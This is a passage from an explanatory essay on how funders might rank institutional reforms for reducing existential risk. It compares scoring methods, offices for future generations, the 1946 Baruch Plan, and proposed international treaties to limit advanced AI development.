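An error that affects every institution equally, such as overestimating total existential risk by a factor of ten, might not change the ranking at all. But errors that affect some institutions more than others could easily reorder it. The whole exercise took 250 to 300 hours, or at most about seven hours for each of the 41 profiles. For 24 of the profiles, the author relied on desk research and had no special knowledge of the institution. None met the highest standard, which required review by several outside experts.

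A funder also can't decide what to do from the ranking alone. "The US Congress" is a place to look for a reform, but a small foundation may have no realistic way to influence it. The Effective Institutions Project later identified nearly 200 concrete opportunities and completed preliminary evaluations of 45. It was impressed by how many were new to it, which is some support for searching widely.

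### Narrowing the field without scores

Founders Pledge, which researches giving opportunities for its members, also narrowed the field in stages but relied more on argument than on numerical scores. It began with about 15 days of research, reported in its *Medium Investigation*, to decide whether a full study was worthwhile. Staff divided reforms into democratic ones, which change how citizens choose or influence governments, and institutional ones, which change how public bodies work. Within each kind, they separated general reforms from those aimed specifically at the long-term future.

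The staff attached confidence levels to some of their judgements. They were 90% confident that reforming campaign finance was not the best option, but only 60% confident that it had little effect on election results. They were also 60% confident that institutional structure is a major reason policies turn out differently, a claim on which the whole subject depends. A score out of ten would not have shown that doubt. They also passed over age-weighted voting, partly because they knew of no organisation to fund.

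The full study, Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report*, works backwards from an ideal world in which existential risk stays very low for a very long time. Even a 0.1% annual chance of extinction would leave humanity only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. Reaching that world would require institutions that foresee, prevent and recover from catastrophes. Building them would require better knowledge, credible ways of getting it to policymakers, stronger incentives to think ahead and political representation for future generations. Founders Pledge then considered which activities might achieve these intermediate aims.

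If a catastrophe is likely soon, a funder should prefer reforms that work quickly, but if the risk is low for now, it can wait and learn. A funder unsure which risk is greatest should favour reforms that help with several. Where a reform is made also matters, because global bodies cover more of the world but may have less power than a single large government.

Founders Pledge also looked for ways a grant could do harm. It might spread dangerous information, or tie concern for future generations to one political party, which could make later reforms much harder. It might also raise the profile of a weak organisation until that organisation displaced a better one.

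The report recommends learning about existential risk and building credibility with policymakers, because this work is most likely to help and least likely to do serious damage. It also favours small, well-functioning countries. A newcomer can gain influence more easily there, mistakes have smaller consequences, and other governments may copy a successful policy. But Founders Pledge accepted that the potential gains from working with a large, powerful government could outweigh these advantages.

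The recommendation to learn first depends heavily on timing. Founders Pledge called a delay of a few years a small sacrifice for better policy, given how long the future could be. That is true if humanity is likely to survive the delay and passing a reform will still be possible afterwards. A funder who thinks a catastrophe may be close would have to choose differently.

### Which criteria recur, overlap or are missing

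The table shows which criteria each method covers, with John's list as he amended it after the comments.

| Criterion | Global Priorities Project | *Institutions for Future Generations* | Effective Institutions Project, specific model | Effective Institutions Project, generic model | Founders Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feasibility or tractability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
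| Existing work by others | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strength of evidence | No | Yes | Through wide ranges | Through wide ranges | Yes |
| Durability | No | Partly, as risk of capture | Yes | No | As a goal |
| Possible harm | In the final reports | Partly, as risk of capture | Yes | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual contribution | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Impact and some form of feasibility are common criteria for judging proposals. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), which comes from a quite different field, judges interventions partly by how much they would reduce the risk of suffering and whether they are realistic to implement.

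Some of the other criteria overlap, so a funder may count the same thing twice. Neglectedness and counterfactual contribution both depend on what other people are doing. If a funder marks a proposal down because it already has plenty of money, and then lowers its estimated contribution for the same reason, the proposal is penalised twice. Strength of evidence can cause the same problem. An untested reform that may well not work should already have a lower expected impact, so a separate low score for evidence penalises it again. A funder might still want that extra penalty because it dislikes unknown odds. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* describes this attitude as ambiguity aversion, a preference for an unlikely outcome with known odds over one whose odds are uncertain. But the funder should apply the penalty deliberately, because it will count against almost every speculative proposal.

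Scorers most often leave out durability. Israel's commissioner for future generations lasted about five years. Suppose a similar office lowered existential risk by one in ten million each year. It would lower the risk by one in two million over five years, and by ten times as much over 50 years. Both cases could easily get the same score for "value if implemented" unless the scorers had agreed how long to assume the office would last.

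Possible harm can change a ranking just as much. If a reform has an 80% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 20% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is 60% of that amount. A scorer who assumes the bad outcome would leave the risk unchanged would put it at 80%. The Global Priorities Project discussed harms only for ideas that had survived the first round, so a riskier proposal could have displaced a safer one before anyone compared their possible harms.

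Counterfactual contribution is hard to score at the start because it depends on who would be supporting the proposal. A second foundation may add little to a reform that already has a wealthy backer, while a retired diplomat who can persuade a reluctant minister may help it greatly. Two organisations could therefore agree on every score in a public shortlist and still be right to choose different proposals.

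## The case for modest, tested reforms

Gathering and scoring proposals helps only if some of them would work, and some reformers doubt that the more ambitious ones would. They think new institutions built to represent the future rarely achieve much, and that money does more good when spent on specific, technical policy changes. John reached a similar conclusion after several years of designing such institutions, so his early proposals are a good place to start.

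### Four remedies for short-term politics

In their chapter on longtermist reform, John and MacAskill blamed political short-termism on officials' ignorance, their motivations and the institutions they work in. Officials rarely know what a policy will do decades from now, so they give its distant benefits little weight. They are also impatient, and they care more about people they know than about future generations. Even a well-informed official who cared about the future would face an election within a few years, budget estimates that stop after a decade, and voters who suspect that the next government will cancel any long-term promise. Each of the four reforms in the chapter targets some of these causes.

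A research institute inside government would mainly supply information. It would choose its own topics, and professional associations, rather than politicians, could pick its researchers. The legislature might also have to read its reports and reply to them. The main example is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies. One analysis credits its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion. Congress abolished the office in 1995, although 91% of congressional staff had rated its reports useful or very useful in a 1990 survey.

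In a futures assembly, the advice would come from citizens chosen by lot, who don't have to win an election, raise money or follow a party line. Because they are a representative sample of the public, a government that ignored them would risk its reputation. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which was also advisory, led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and it helped shape the national climate plan. The Irish case shows that an assembly can bring about major legal change, but it is weaker evidence on whether members would make sacrifices today for people a century from now.

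A posterity impact statement would work like the environmental assessments that many governments already require. Legislators would publish a bill's likely long-term effects, which the opposing party could then use against them. The penalty for a harmful bill might be only embarrassment, or legislators might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. Lord Bird introduced a bill in the UK's House of Lords that would have required public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead.

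The legislative house for future generations would have real power. Citizens chosen by lot, some of them experts, would pursue measurable long-term targets, and their pensions would depend on outcomes decades later. John and MacAskill offered it as an idea for the coming decades and centuries, but thought governments could adopt the other three reforms right away, so they too recommended starting with smaller changes.

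### Who the new bodies would serve

In July 2020 the physicist Jess Riedel published objections in the spirit of public choice theory, which assumes that politicians, officials and voters pursue their own interests as people do in a market. He asked what would stop short-term interests from capturing a government research institute, and why the researchers couldn't work at universities on government grants. He also asked why members of a futures assembly would serve future citizens when nobody would enforce their mandate or give them feedback. And he suspected that people would use posterity impact statements to block projects they disliked for present-day reasons. Environmental impact statements already have this problem, even though people can often check their predictions within a reasonable time.

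An assembly with a mandate to represent people in 2200 would still consist of people alive today, and any lobby could claim that its cause would benefit people in 2200.

John replied that governments already have more expertise than they can absorb and need a trusted, non-partisan body to summarise it. Professional associations or a lottery could choose its staff, and frequent turnover would make capture harder. He assumed that nearly everyone already cares somewhat about the future, and that an assembly would remove the pressures that keep politicians from acting on that concern. He did not claim that sitting in an assembly would make people care more. He had the most trouble answering the objection to impact statements. An independent research body could write them instead of politicians, but he remained quite uncertain how to prevent obstruction.

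Dwarkesh Patel, in *Evaluation of Longtermist Institutional Reform*, worried that even an honest institute could give harmful advice. In the 1970s many experts expected oil production to peak by the 1990s. He argued that a government institute for long-term research would have recommended stockpiling foreign oil, which would have made heating and transport unaffordable for the poorest people. He would also make one agency responsible for impact statements, because a government can replace an agency head who makes unreasonable judgements but has no such control over many courts.

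### Rewarding politicians decades later

John returned to the problem of incentives in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*. He had some evidence that a mandate alone might be enough. When researchers in Japan asked parents to vote on behalf of their children, a sizeable minority chose a different party from their usual one. But parents know and love their children, so this is limited evidence about how people would treat strangers in the distant future.

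One proposal is to pay assembly members a bonus long after they leave office, based on how well they served future people. In the simplest version, auditors set the bonus about 30 years later. Members who serve in their thirties would collect it at about 60, which gives them a financial reason to look 20 to 30 years ahead.

A chain of assemblies could extend this further. Suppose assembly A serves in 2030, B in 2060 and C in 2090. B sets A's bonus. C then sets B's bonus, based partly on how well B judged A. B therefore has a reason to judge A by standards that C will share, which gives A a reason to care what people will think in 2090. Each further assembly adds another 30 years.

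If everyone knows which assembly will be the last, that assembly has no bonus to lose, because no successor will pay it one. The scheme then works only if earlier assemblies trust the last one to judge fairly out of a sense of justice, as juries do. If nobody knows which will be the last, each assembly can expect another to follow it. Cooperation can continue indefinitely, but so can corruption, with every assembly paying its predecessor regardless of what that predecessor did. John expects the official mandate and the threat of repeal to prevent such corruption.

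The economist Charlotte Siegmann wrote an appendix that gives a condition for the chain to hold:

> γ < 1 − δ

Here γ is how much an auditor values giving a dollar to the previous assembly, compared with having a dollar now. The right-hand side is what a dollar promised in 30 years is worth to the auditor today, after allowing for impatience, death and the chance of repeal. An auditor who likes handing out money will refuse an undeserved bonus only if the auditor's own reward for judging properly is at least γ ÷ (1 − δ) times that bonus. If that ratio is above one, each assembly needs a larger reward than the one before, and the cost grows without limit.

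The risk of repeal can easily prevent this condition from being met. With a 10% chance of repeal each year, the scheme has a 4% chance of lasting 30 years, so a promised dollar is worth at most 4 cents. John suggests guaranteeing that temporary auditors would still pay the bonuses after a repeal, but a government hostile enough to abolish the assembly might cancel the guarantee too.

He acknowledges that nobody has implemented anything like this. He also thinks it might make policymakers consider the next hundred to thousand years, but probably not the next million. This limitation matters less for existential risk than for other long-term problems, since people can exist a million years from now only if humanity survives the next thousand.

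### What happened to real offices

Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched the countries that the research group Freedom House rates as free. He found 25 public bodies, some since discontinued, that represent the interests of future generations to a government or parliament across many policy areas. Some are independent experts, while others are advisory bodies inside government or councils of interested groups. Most can state their views but often have no way to respond when a government ignores them.

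Israel's commissioner for future generations was among the strongest. According to *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026), the Knesset, Israel's parliament, sent him all its non-confidential bills, and he could decide how long he needed to assess them. He could therefore delay a bill, a power that is especially useful when a budget deadline is near. He avoided using it aggressively because a simple majority could change the law that created his office.

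The commissioner had up to four staff and a budget of about €400,000 a year. The office launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded. If the budget was the same in all five years, each success cost an average of about €21,500. That looks like excellent value, although the total includes amendments to existing laws and some of the changes might have happened without him.

His work included the coastline, pensions, education and preventive medicine. The law excluded foreign and security policy from his mandate, so he could not work on the risk of nuclear war. When his term ended in 2006, the post stayed vacant, contrary to the law, until Israel formally abolished it in 2010. The reasons given included cost and conflict over how strong the mandate should be.

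Hungary's commissioner dealt mainly with the environment and could investigate complaints. John and MacAskill date the end of the office to 2012, which is only partly right. That year Hungary merged its separate ombudsmen into one office and kept the commissioner as a deputy with less independence. *Potential Institutions for Future Generations* (Fairbrother 2024) describes the present ombudsman as protecting the constitutional right to a healthy environment, with powers to obtain information and seek action from the Constitutional Court. In 2018 that court struck down a bill that would have let people drill wells without a permit. The ombudsman had opposed the bill, but the country's president brought the court challenge, so it is hard to know how much the ombudsman contributed.

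The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has existed since 2016. The commissioner reviews how well public bodies consider long-term wellbeing and makes recommendations. The bodies must respond publicly, but the commissioner cannot overturn their decisions. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned relief road for the M4 motorway, and the first minister cancelled it in 2019. He cited the cost and the environmental damage, so the project might have failed without her. A second commissioner took over in 2023. Labour led every Welsh government during the office's first nine years, so its survival through that period is weak evidence that it can outlast a change of ruling party.

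Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and later made it permanent. Its members are ordinary legislators who study long-term questions and respond to a report on the future that the government must submit each term. The committee has survived many changes of government, but it mostly produces reports, and particular laws are hard to trace to its work.

These cases broadly fit the idea that powerful offices provoke opposition while weak ones last, but there are exceptions. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment even though it had no formal powers, and Hungary's office survived in a weaker form. The sample is also tiny, with only two powerful offices. Even if Hungary's counts as a failure, both would fail a quarter of the time if half of all powerful offices survived.

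Survival is also a poor measure of success, because nobody has a reason to abolish an office that changes nothing. Such an office may even take attention away from something better. Rose and Hoffmann say that a good institution must influence decisions while being feasible, legitimate and able to survive political change. The Israeli commissioner's reluctance to use his power of delay shows how hard it is to do all of this at once.

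### The United Nations and the European Union

In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which isn't legally binding. The secretary-general had proposed a special envoy to advise on how policies affect future generations and to encourage better use of forecasting and similar methods. The declaration takes note of this proposal but doesn't create the post. It schedules the first formal review of governments' progress for the General Assembly session that begins in 2028.

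Earlier declarations are a reason to expect only modest results. UNESCO issued one on the same subject in 1997, and Fairbrother also cites a count of nearly 400 General Assembly resolutions that mention future generations.

The EU went a little further in 2024, when Glenn Micallef became the first European commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness, alongside youth, culture and sport. Rose and Hoffmann regard such posts as important building blocks but warn that they often have few resources and limited access to the main decisions. Other commissioners are responsible for climate, health and technology policy, so the new post has little direct influence over existential risk.

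### What the public would support

Modest reforms have an advantage if they are more popular, and there is some evidence that they are. Fairbrother surveyed 1,000 adults in each of six countries (Sweden, Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria and the United States) about ten possible institutions. A publicly funded expert council, which would analyse how government actions affect future generations and recommend what to do, came first in five countries and fourth in the United States. These proposals were also generally popular:

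- reserving seats in parliament for members under 35
- requiring legislators to debate a law's consequences for future generations before passing it
- letting people sue the government on behalf of future generations

The two lowest-ranked proposals in every country were lowering the voting age to 15 and making future generations pay for programmes that mostly benefit them, which is meant to make long-term spending easier to accept. The low ranking of the voting age proposal may not matter much. John's later research found that giving young people more power does little for future generations, although a 20-year-old is about 10% more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for environmental protection.

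People who supported one institution tended to support others, with most correlations between 0.2 and 0.5 (1 would be a perfect correlation). People who trusted existing institutions also tended to support new ones. This may be a problem for reformers, since distrust of government is one reason people give up on long-term policy. Political ideology made little difference in most countries, though in the United States people on the right were somewhat more favourable.

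Fairbrother also showed each respondent one of four messages, chosen at random. These included a warning that representing future generations would probably mean paying more for things that benefit them, and an explanation that better long-term decisions could reduce catastrophic risks. None had a detectable effect on support, perhaps because they were too brief.

The respondents belonged to paid online panels, and those in India and Nigeria were disproportionately young, urban and well educated, so the differences between countries may not be real. Respondents were also giving their first reaction to a short description, without hearing any opposing arguments. That kind of support can disappear quickly. Israel's commission had broad backing in the Knesset when it began but lasted only one term.

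### Whether reform has failed or hardly been tried

John had grown less optimistic by 2023 because he had found little strong literature and few success stories, and because institutions for the future seemed hard to get right. He still favoured a few general reforms, such as bringing more technical expertise into government and lowering the discount rate, the percentage by which governments reduce the value of a benefit for each year they must wait for it. A benefit worth $1 million in 100 years counts as about $20,000 today at a rate of 4%, and about $138,000 at 2%. Lowering the rate could affect thousands of spending decisions without anyone having to represent future generations.

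John concluded that extra money and effort would do more good in existential risk policy, especially AI policy, than in designing new institutions.

A commenter on Patel's essay similarly argued for focused projects over broad rules that apply to every department. One example was the 1992 Spaceguard Survey Report, in which a NASA working group proposed a telescope search for dangerous asteroids. Astronomers have since found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide. Few efforts to reduce a global catastrophic risk have such a measurable result. The commenter thought rules often work best once a specific solution exists. Governments can require smoke alarms, for example, because the alarms work and are worth the money. In the same way, a public project might make equipment for sterilising or sequencing pathogens cheaper before any law requires people to install it.

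The record supports John's conclusion about where the next dollar should go much more strongly than it supports the claim that institutional reform fails in general. No government has tried a legislative house for future generations or delayed bonuses, and most existing bodies can only advise. Israel's commissioner and Hungary's ombudsman were not set up to work on existential risk. John still hoped that someone would find better ideas, and would have been excited to see many more economists and political scientists work on the problem.

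But the lack of trials is some evidence about feasibility. Any democracy could have set up a futures assembly, since one is cheap and has no binding powers. If none has, politicians probably see little to gain from it.

The effect of a specific policy on existential risk is just as hard to measure. The main advantage of such a policy is that fewer things have to go right. A rule on dangerous pathogen research has to pass and then work. An office for future generations has to survive, take up the subject and persuade the government to adopt the rule, which then has to work. Suppose the chances of the office's three steps are 50%, 20% and 10%. The office then has a 1% chance of producing the rule, and a direct campaign with a 3% chance would be three times as likely to get it adopted.

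The office could still be the better investment if it lasted for decades, because it could press for many rules, including some on dangers nobody has noticed yet. That possibility matters little to a funder who expects most of the risk in the next ten years, but a good deal more to one who thinks the risk will be spread over centuries.

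## The case for ambitious international measures

A national rule on dangerous pathogen research covers only the laboratories in that country. If a laboratory abroad releases an engineered virus, people in the country with the rule will catch it too. Supporters of ambitious international measures think that several of the worst existential risks cross borders in this way, and that the reforms a single government could pass this year would barely reduce them.

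Their argument has four steps:

1. Some risks come from any actor that can build or use a dangerous technology.
2. An agreement that binds only some of these actors leaves the others free to cause the catastrophe, so most of the risk remains.
3. Only near-universal control would therefore lower the risk much.
4. Near-universal control looks unlikely, so a funder who ranks proposals by feasibility will put it last and choose measures that cannot work.

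This is a good objection to ranking by feasibility alone, but not to the formula for a grant's value, which already assigns zero to a measure that cannot work. The funder still has to estimate how much an incomplete agreement would achieve, and may too easily assume that half an agreement brings half the benefit.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

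His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the alternative history, anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. No government could keep the method secret for long, because scientists elsewhere would rediscover it, and nobody could confiscate all the world's glass and metal. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be thousands of such people.

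The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing an attack, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

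Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, and an international agreement would help with some more than others:

- In "easy nukes", almost anyone can cause mass destruction. Every state would have to police its population extremely well, and one state that refused could endanger everybody.
- In "safe first strike", a weapon gives a large advantage to whichever state attacks first. The dangerous actors may be only a handful of powerful states, so an agreement among them could be enough.
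- In "worse global warming", huge numbers of people each profit from doing a little damage. Most of them have to stop, but the world can tolerate a few who don't.
- In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment has a hidden catastrophic effect. Cooperation alone wouldn't help, because the experimenters would all have agreed to go ahead.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His definition of devastation includes events much less severe than an existential catastrophe, such as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in global output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology ever threatened humanity's survival.

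Bostrom also accepts that smaller measures can help. When a dangerous biological technique is new, only specialists in certain laboratories may be able to use it, and screening them could reduce the risk for several years. A few closely monitored companies could also make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. But he argues that such measures protect against only some black balls. A general defence would need very effective policing and strong global governance, both of which carry serious dangers.

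He also doubts that governments can wait until a danger is obvious. Both Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. International negotiations can take many years, but an easily used weapon could be deployed within days of its discovery.

### Proportional and threshold payoffs

Suppose 100 countries contribute equally to a danger and an agreement binds 80 of them. If the benefit rises in proportion to coverage, the agreement provides about 80% of the benefit of a universal one. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions works roughly like this, because each tonne a member avoids does some good whatever other countries do. If protection requires nearly every country to join, the same agreement may achieve almost nothing. Bostrom's example is a biological weapon so powerful that a single malicious use could kill billions.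 He thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack safeguards against it.

The shape of the curve depends partly on how dangerous each actor is. If *n* uncontrolled actors each have an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to 100 actors and an agreement that completely stops 80 of them.

| Chance that each actor causes a catastrophe | Risk without an agreement | Risk with 80 actors stopped | Share of risk removed |
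|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2.0% | 79% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 64% | 35% |
| 20% | almost 100% | 98.8% | 1% |

In the top row, partial coverage reduces risk almost in proportion to the share of actors covered. A threshold appears only when each remaining actor is so dangerous that 20 of them pose nearly as much risk as 100. This weakens the second step of the argument for ambitious measures. Someone who puts the total risk from engineered pandemics at a few per cent cannot conclude that partial coverage is useless just because many laboratories could cause such a pandemic.

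However, a threshold can also arise because dangerous work may move to countries outside the agreement, or because the countries that refuse to join may be the most dangerous. If the 20 holdouts account for 90% of the risk, an agreement among the other 80 removes only 10% of it.

Uncertainty about the technology can have a similar effect. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and the number needed could be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) equally likely. Halving the group then prevents disaster only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000, which has a probability of 7.5%. Shrinking the group by 80% would remove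 about 17% of the risk, and halving the risk would require shrinking the group by 99%.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Nuclear weapons provide the main historical test of whether governments will accept near-universal control. In March 1946 a US government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed a plan prepared by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the planners did not think inspections would be enough. They wanted a UN Atomic Development Authority to control the world's supply of uranium and other raw materials for bombs and run every activity with a military use. Countries could still do peaceful research and operate power stations.

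President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but made the plan tougher. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech of 14 June, which included these terms:

- The Authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and license and inspect the rest.
- It would survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its first tasks.
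- No country could use its Security Council veto to protect a state that broke the rules.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

A monopoly would also have made violations easier to recognise. Inspectors wouldn't have had to work out whether a national plant was secretly serving a weapons programme, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority's control would have been illegal.

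The Soviet Union replied five days later with a plan that would have banned atomic weapons and destroyed existing ones within three months, while letting each country set the penalties for violations and keeping the veto. Each side was asking the other to take most of the risk first. On 30 December the commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). Zaidi and Dafoe note that people understood these abstentions as an effective veto.

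Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were necessary to produce it. One cause was the order of the stages. The survey would have revealed Soviet uranium resources before the United States gave up anything comparable, and the Americans could then have walked away. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium resources and its scientific progress, and that under the plan it would have to show both at once.

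Inspection was another problem, because checks thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have given foreigners access that Soviet leaders considered a threat to their security. Stalin had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but didn't necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

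Many American officials were only weakly committed too. They wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and thought the Soviet Union was many years from having its own. It tested one in August 1949. Baruch also put much of his effort into the veto issue, although delegates privately called that part of his plan "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless in practice, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war.

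A donor in 1946 therefore probably could not have rescued the plan by paying for better drafting or more lobbying. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that even much better policymaking would have been enough. They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock, such as Stalin dying in 1945, might have changed the outcome. The plan also got surprisingly far. Less than a year after Hiroshima, the only country with atomic bombs officially proposed handing control of the technology to an international body, which would have sounded absurd before the war.

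Much weaker arrangements followed. The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 with what Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) calls "partial measures" against the spread of nuclear weapons. It later became the inspector for the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Meanwhile, the arms race took the number of nuclear weapons from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

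Both payoff curves fit parts of this history. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and other efforts to stop their spread. Each state that goes without them probably reduces the danger, so partial coverage has been worth having. But the two superpowers together had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and an agreement that kept every other country from getting nuclear weapons would have left the danger from those warheads in place.

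### What an AI treaty would require

Some researchers want similar controls on advanced AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, has since written a much more detailed draft. MIRI's treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone knows how to do so safely.

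Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the full text. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes its fifteen articles, and Scher and colleagues published a conference version in July 2026. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. Its main requirements are:

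- No one could train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training with more than 10²² would need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility.
- Governments would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, or that makes violations harder to detect.
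- Members could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence. As a last resort, they could attack the facilities involved.

The training limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was trained with about four times as many operations as the draft would allow. People could still use existing models and develop AI for narrow purposes such as medical diagnosis.

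Verification would start with the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML produces the machines that TSMC needs, so inspectors could track new chips from a few factories. To find existing chips, inspectors would need sales records, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They would then have continuing physical access to the chips to check that nobody was using them for banned training. Any member could also request a short-notice inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run.

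Research is harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ now. Developers could then train a model as powerful as the treaty's upper limit once allowed without being monitored.

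In the draft, Scher and colleagues also estimate how much time partial coverage might gain. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the rules elsewhere, it might take a couple of years for another developer to reach the same point. So the main benefit of a partial agreement would be delay. That delay would be worth little if nobody used it, but two years could be very valuable if that were long enough to bring in other countries or find a way to make superintelligence safe.

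The strength of the threshold depends on how dangerous each developer would be. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, which puts AI near the bottom of the table above. A reader who thinks a careful developer would probably succeed could reasonably prefer an agreement that stopped only careless ones.

The potential benefit is so large that supporters can justify working on the treaty even if it will probably fail. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. If the treaty would halve that risk, a campaign that raised the chance of adoption by a hundredth of a percentage point would lower existential risk by one in 200,000. That is 25 times the benefit of Grant A, the research-unit grant in the earlier example. However, a real campaign might not raise the chance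 of adoption at all.

MIRI's draft avoids one of the Baruch Plan's problems by having the United States and China govern by unanimous agreement, which gives each a veto. This should make the treaty easier for them to accept, but it also seems to let either country block a formal finding against itself. Individual members could still act on credible evidence, but among great powers that would again mean threatening war. The draft also keeps the Baruch Plan's conflict between openness and security, since data centres hold commercial and military secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information.

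AI may be harder to control than the atomic bomb in some respects. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead its development, businesses already use it widely, and its worst dangers are less obvious. World leaders in 1946 had seen what atomic weapons did to two cities. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement, although MIRI thinks a crisis or a near miss could change that quickly.

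### A joint international project

Another approach would let the most advanced work continue, but only in one shared project. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), in 2024 researchers explicitly revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control and applied it to AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* compares an "International Monopoly" of this kind with two alternatives. The first would try to stop dangerous AI from spreading to more countries, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons. This might be a necessary foundation, but it could work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons. The second would place verified limits on everyone. It would address more risks, but some verification problems may have no technical solution.

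The same analysis finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which is a direct objection to MIRI's draft. Major powers might accept a monopoly more easily, because members would share the technology instead of giving it up. As with Baruch's Authority, any large training run outside the project would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

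But a shared project still has to build the technology safely. Scher and colleagues see it as a way to avoid a race, but argue that an international body would know no better than a company how to make superintelligence follow human values. They would consider a globally monitored project only after researchers had spent years showing they could solve such problems. The choice between a ban and a joint project therefore depends mainly on whether competition between developers or the difficulty of the engineering is the greater danger. Either approach would require controlling chips in nearly every country. Signore Galilei instead takes 1946 to show that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than any monopoly.

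### Stepping stones and substitutes

Advocates of gradual reform reply that small agreements lead to large ones, because inspectors get practice, officials from rival countries come to know each other, and each government finds out whether the other keeps its promises. MIRI itself suggests a gradual route, in which the United States and China would begin by tracking their own chips and jointly promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then warn each other of major training runs and test inspection methods together before negotiating binding limits.

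*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their nuclear missiles. It concedes that the agreements did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals but says they paved the way for later cuts. That may be right, but the deeper cuts came after Mikhail Gorbachev had transformed Soviet policy, and they might have happened without SALT.

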